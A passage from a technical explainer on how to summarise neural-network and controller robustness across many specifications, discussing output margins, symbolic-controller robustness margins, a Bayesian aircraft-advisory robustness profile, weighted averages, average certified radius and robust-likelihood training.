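The inequalities that define a safe set need scaling as well. For the logits (2.0, 1.2, −0.5) from the first section, the true class leads by 0.8, but the straight-line distance to the edge of the safe set is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, because an error can lower the first logit and raise the second at the same time. *R-Function Representation and Composition for Flexibility Analysis and Robust Design Spaces* (Kucherenko, Pistikopoulos and Lamakani, 2026) gives the general rule for a polytope. The distance from a point inside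 to the boundary is the smallest value obtained by dividing the slack in each inequality by the length of its row of coefficients.

Outside the polytope, the same calculation can understate the distance to the nearest acceptable point. For one point in their example, the smallest normalised slack is −0.2, but the nearest acceptable point is 0.283 away. This happens because the calculation measures the distance to the line through each side, and near a corner the closest point on that line may lie beyond the end of the side.

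Even with consistent scaling, the minimum depends only on the weakest specification, so a model with margins of 0.2 and 0.2 gets the same score as one with margins of 0.2 and 5. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) replaces the minimum of two positive margins x and y with 1/(1/x + 1/y), which gives 0.1 for the first model and about 0.19 for the second. However, the result is no longer a distance. Kucherenko and colleagues use another smooth formula, x + y − √(x² + y²), applied repeatedly when there are more than two margins. At the centre of their example region it gives 0.046, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.110. Both formulas suit a search for better models, but a claim about tolerated output errors should use the minimum.

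### Which sets to intersect, and when

A recent robustness margin for control systems avoids an empty intersection by choosing carefully which sets to intersect. A symbolic controller divides a machine's possible states into finitely many cells and chooses an action for each. For each cell and action, the designer computes a set that contains all the successor states, which are the states the machine could reach next. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, ask how large a disturbance the machine can undergo before the controller loses its guarantee.

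The algorithm that builds the controller produces a list of sets of states. For a safety task, these sets shrink step by step until only states remain from which the machine can stay safe forever. For each cell and action, the margin is then calculated as follows:

1. Select the sets in the list that contain all the successor states.
2. Intersect the selected sets.
3. Find the largest amount by which the successor states can spread in every direction without leaving that intersection.

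Suppose the successor states fill the interval from 4 to 5, and the list contains the intervals [0, 10], [3, 7] and [8, 12]. The intersection of all three is empty, so using them all would give a margin of zero. Only the first two contain the successor states, and their intersection is [3, 7], which leaves a margin of 1.

Ait Si, Girard and Saoud prove that disturbances below this margin do not change the calculation that produced the controller, so the same controller still works. If a disturbance exceeds the margin for any cell and action, at least one step of the calculation changes, so the proof of correctness no longer applies, although the controller may still work. For safety tasks, the margin is the distance from the successor states to the edge of the region where the controller can keep the machine safe.

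The selection resembles R(x), but using it for a list of robustness specifications would be a mistake. R(x) selects safe sets by the *input*, while this margin selects sets by where the system *ends up*. For a classifier, selecting by outcome would drop every specification that the classifier violates, so no margin could be negative. Ait Si and colleagues can use this selection because they start from a controller that already works and ask what would break it.

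Kucherenko and colleagues make a related point about when to combine sets. In their problem, an engineer fixes the design of a process plant, and conditions such as temperature then vary within a known range. For each available technology, they first find the set of designs that work under every condition in the range. They take the union of these sets only after that step, then intersect it with other limits and remove prohibited combinations.

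Suppose an engineer has to choose between two technologies before knowing the weather. One works only on cold days and the other only on warm days, so neither works all year. Combining the two before certifying them would still make the plant look robust, because whatever the weather, one of the two works.

Joint probabilistic robustness follows the same order, because it tests each specification separately before combining the results. The merged specification combines first.

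The plant example also shows that a design's margin for varying conditions is different from its margin for manufacturing error. One design tolerates the full range of conditions but lies exactly on the edge of the set of robust designs, so a tiny manufacturing error could remove that tolerance. Similarly, a network has both a certified radius, which measures how far its inputs may vary, and an output margin, which measures how much its outputs may change. A report should state which margin it gives.

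### A result for every specification

A profile gives a separate result for each specification, such as a certified radius or bounds on P_safe, so readers can see which specifications are weak.

For a network with fixed weights, a profile of radii also gives a joint guarantee. A network that meets a specification on one ball meets it on every smaller ball with the same centre, so if the smallest certified radius in the profile is 0.02, the network meets every specification at radius 0.02.

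Among the works discussed here, the largest published profile of a Bayesian system comes from the aircraft study by Wicker and colleagues described in the first section. The system consists of 40 Bayesian networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units. It advises a pilot to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or indicates that the aircraft is clear of conflict. In each of the roughly 1.8 million cells, the correct advisory must score highest. Wicker and colleagues called a cell safe if the lower bound on P_safe was above 0.98, unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05, and undecided otherwise. The whole calculation took 61 hours.

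| Correct advisory | Cells | Certified safe | Certified unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 795,853 | 77.9% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak left | 324,443 | 79.3% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| Weak right | 323,175 | 79.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Strong left | 178,853 | 53.4% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| Strong right | 189,991 | 55.0% | 37.0% | 7.9% |
| All | 1,812,315 | 74.0% | 20.6% | 5.9% |

In some rows of the original table, the three groups do not sum to the stated total. For strong left they sum to 189,763 cells, 10,910 too many, and the percentages in that row match the larger number. The rows for clear of conflict and weak left are off by 49 and 28 cells. Recalculating the overall shares from the three groups gives 73.6%, 20.5% and 5.9%, so the errors hardly affect the main result.

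A more serious doubt, raised in the previous section, is that five weight boxes of the stated size cannot produce a lower bound of 0.98. They also cannot produce an upper bound below 0.05, which would require unsafe boxes holding more than 95% of the posterior. The table is therefore better evidence of what a profile can show than of how safe these networks are.

The system's performance differs greatly between advisories and is worst when the correct advice is a strong turn, which is presumably when a mistake matters most. Wicker and colleagues suspect that there were too few training examples of strong turns, and suggest collecting more. That remedy would not have been apparent from the overall figure of 74%.

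They also compare the 74% with the system's accuracy of 92%, and conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because the 18 points may include undecided cells. A cell may be undecided because its bounds are too loose to settle the matter, or because they show quite precisely that half the posterior fails. Publishing both bounds for each cell would distinguish the two cases.

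Merging all the cells would give a robustness of zero, for the same reason that merging the ten digits does, and would hide the difference between weak and strong turns.

The profile is still not a joint guarantee, because different networks may fail in different cells. A single certified unsafe cell limits the probability of meeting every specification in the full list to less than 0.05, and the table has 374,577 such cells. The percentages also don't describe typical flights, because they count every cell equally, however rarely aircraft enter it.

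### Two radii for each input

For other tasks in the same preprint, Wicker and colleagues report two radii per input. The maximum robust radius is the largest ℓ∞ radius at which they can prove that P_safe is above a chosen threshold. The minimum unrobust radius is the smallest at which they can prove that P_safe is below a second threshold. They set both thresholds to 0.7. They find the maximum robust radius by starting at zero and adding 0.01 until the proof fails, and the minimum unrobust radius by starting at 0.5 and working downwards.

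P_safe can only fall as the ball grows, so the radius at which it crosses 0.7 lies between these two radii. The typical radii were about 0.03 and 0.06 for a network that predicts the strength of concrete, and about 0.18 and just under 0.32 for one that predicts the output of a power plant. Wicker and colleagues describe the concrete results as more robust, but by these numbers the power plant network is more robust. The concrete network has the narrower gap between its radii, so its bounds are more precise.

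On MNIST, the gap widened as the networks became wider or deeper. A reader given only the maximum robust radius could not tell whether a larger network was less robust or just harder to certify.

The smallest radius in such a profile does not give the joint guarantee it gives for fixed weights. If four specifications each hold with probability 0.7 at some radius, there may still be no network that meets all four.

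### Weighted averages

To reduce a profile to one number, choose weights πᵢ that add up to 1 and report

average = π₁P₁ + … + πₖPₖ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that a drawn network meets specification i. This is the probability that a randomly drawn network meets a randomly drawn specification. Wicker proposes it in place of the merged specification. The thesis also considers multiplying the probabilities, but a single zero would then erase all information about the other specifications, which makes training difficult.

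In the example with five equally likely networks, the probabilities for A and B are 0.8 and 0.4. Their equally weighted average is 0.6, while the joint probability is 0.4. The average is higher because networks that meet only A also contribute to it.

The average is never below the joint probability, because a network that meets the whole list meets whichever specification is drawn. With equal weights, the lower limit from the previous section becomes

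P_joint ≥ 1 − k × (1 − average).

For ten specifications, this is above zero only if the average exceeds 0.9. If the average is 1 and every weight is positive, each specification holds with probability 1, and so does the whole list.

A high average can hide a specification that always fails. Suppose every network in the posterior meets the same 99 of 100 specifications and violates the other one. The average is 0.99 and the joint probability is 0. If instead 99% of the networks meet all 100 specifications and the rest meet none, the average and the joint probability are both 0.99.

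The aircraft table shows a similar gap. If its bounds are correct, the average of P_safe over all cells lies between about 0.72 and 0.81, while the joint probability is below 0.05.

Weights can make an important specification count for more, but a model that always fails it can still get a high average. If the specification that always fails had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the average would still be 0.8. An engineer who chose the weights after seeing the results could also raise the average without improving the model.

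The average is the right measure when a system draws a new network for each request and πᵢ is the share of requests that concern specification i. We can estimate it by repeatedly drawing a network and a specification at random and checking that pair. This takes as many samples as estimating the joint probability to the same precision, but each sample needs only one check, however many specifications are on the list.

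Averaging radii is riskier than averaging probabilities, because a radius has no natural upper limit. If one image out of ten has a certified radius of 5 and the other nine have 0, the average is 0.5, which is higher than the average for a network with a radius of 0.4 on all ten images.

Sun, Mao and colleagues show that this happens in practice in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024). Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which gives a certified radius. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also find that existing training methods raise the average while making networks less robust on hard images. They reached the best average published for CIFAR-10 at the time by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend reporting how the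 accuracy on noisy copies is distributed over the images, which is a kind of profile.

### The robust likelihood

Averages over specifications have also been used as training objectives. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) built such an average into Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, and Wicker develops the idea in the thesis chapter that rejects the merged specification.

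For a classifier, the likelihood that Bayes' rule uses for one image is normally the softmax output for its true class y. The robust likelihood replaces this with an average of worst cases:

p(y | x, w) = average over ε ~ p_ε of the lowest softmax output for y within distance ε of x.

The distribution p_ε over perturbation sizes serves as the weights πᵢ. In the main experiments, the size is 0 with probability λ and a fixed number η otherwise. If λ is 0.25 and the softmax output is 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 at worst in the ball, the robust likelihood is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

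The averaging covers only the inputs around a single image. The likelihoods of different images are still multiplied, as in ordinary Bayesian training, so good results on one image do not simply average out a failure on another.

An average can still hide a complete failure around one image. Ordinary adversarial training averages the *logarithms* of the two outputs, while the robust likelihood averages the outputs and then takes the logarithm. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.01 and λ = 0.25, the loss is 3.48 for adversarial training and 1.46 for the robust likelihood. As the worst output approaches zero, the adversarial training loss grows without limit, but the robust likelihood loss never exceeds about 1.49. Wicker notes that the two losses differ and leaves open how much this matters in practice.

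Finding the exact worst output is rarely feasible, but an attack or interval bound propagation can approximate it. An attack may miss the worst input and so overstate the robust likelihood. Interval bound propagation gives a range for each logit over the ball. Applying softmax to the lowest logit for the true class and the highest for every other class gives a lower bound on the true class's output. For example, if the true class's logit is at least 1.0 and the other two are at most 0.2 and −1.0, the true class's output is at least 0.63.

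The experiments compared the ordinary likelihood with both approximations, using up to five methods of approximating the posterior. They measured the share of test images with a certified decision. On MNIST, the ordinary likelihood gave a certified accuracy of zero for every method. Training with attacks raised accuracy *under attack* to around 80%, but interval bounds still certified nothing. Training with interval bounds gave these best results:

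| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 75% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 50% |

Interval training also roughly doubled the average certified radius. The objection from Sun, Mao and colleagues can be raised against that average but not against the certified accuracies, because each image counts at most once toward an accuracy.

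The choice of p_ε affected the results. Lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25, which puts more weight on the worst case, raised one method's certified accuracy on MNIST by about 50 percentage points. Wicker also tried two continuous distributions, a Rayleigh and an exponential, each with a scale of 0.1. With attacks they improved robustness by 4 to 5%, but with interval bounds they did worse than the two-value distribution.

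Wicker suggests that the continuous distributions produced weaker perturbations during training. They reach the target size of 0.1 less often, with probabilities of 61% and 37% compared with 75%. But their average size is larger, 0.125 and 0.1 compared with 0.075, so weaker perturbations may not be the full explanation. Unusually large balls, for which interval bounds are loose, could also have contributed.

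Robust training can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2023 preprint, Wicker and colleagues used the robust likelihood for the traffic-sign network described earlier. The network was 98% accurate without it, but they could not certify any images. Using the robust likelihood lowered accuracy to 72% and let them certify correct decisions for 53.8% of 250 images at a radius of 2/255.

The original motivation was to resist ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together, but the experiments used only ℓ∞ balls of different sizes around the same image. Those balls are nested and share a safe set, so merging them would also have been exact. The results show that interval bounds help to train certifiable Bayesian networks, but not how well an average handles specifications with different requirements.

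Later work has extended the idea. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) likewise reduces the certified training of a random network to that of ordinary ones, but for variational autoencoders, which compress data and generate new examples. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) also trains a posterior on an adversarial loss and adds guarantees about performance on new data, though for much simpler models.

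*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over attacks. The likelihood of an image becomes its average likelihood over the altered versions an attacker might produce. The distribution can mix several attack methods, each with its own uncertain settings, which suits an engineer who has a good idea of what attackers will do. But a rare attack that always succeeds may barely lower the average, so a high likelihood under this model does not certify any input set.

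### Guarantees and blind spots

In this table, "fixed model" means a network with fixed weights or the single decision made from a whole posterior.

| Summary | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest output margin (fixed model) | If positive, the model meets every specification and tolerates any smaller output error | Depends on units and scaling; ignores all but the weakest specification |
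| Smallest certified radius (fixed model) | The model meets every specification at that radius | One hard input, or one loose bound, can determine the result |
| Profile of bounds on P_safe | Bounds for each specification separately | Whether the same networks fail on different specifications |
| Share of specifications with P_safe above a threshold | At least that share holds with the stated probability | Which specifications fail, and how badly |
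| Weighted average of P_safe | The probability that a random network meets a random specification | A specification that always fails; the choice of weights |
| Average certified radius | None for any particular input | Large radii on easy inputs can outweigh failures on hard ones |
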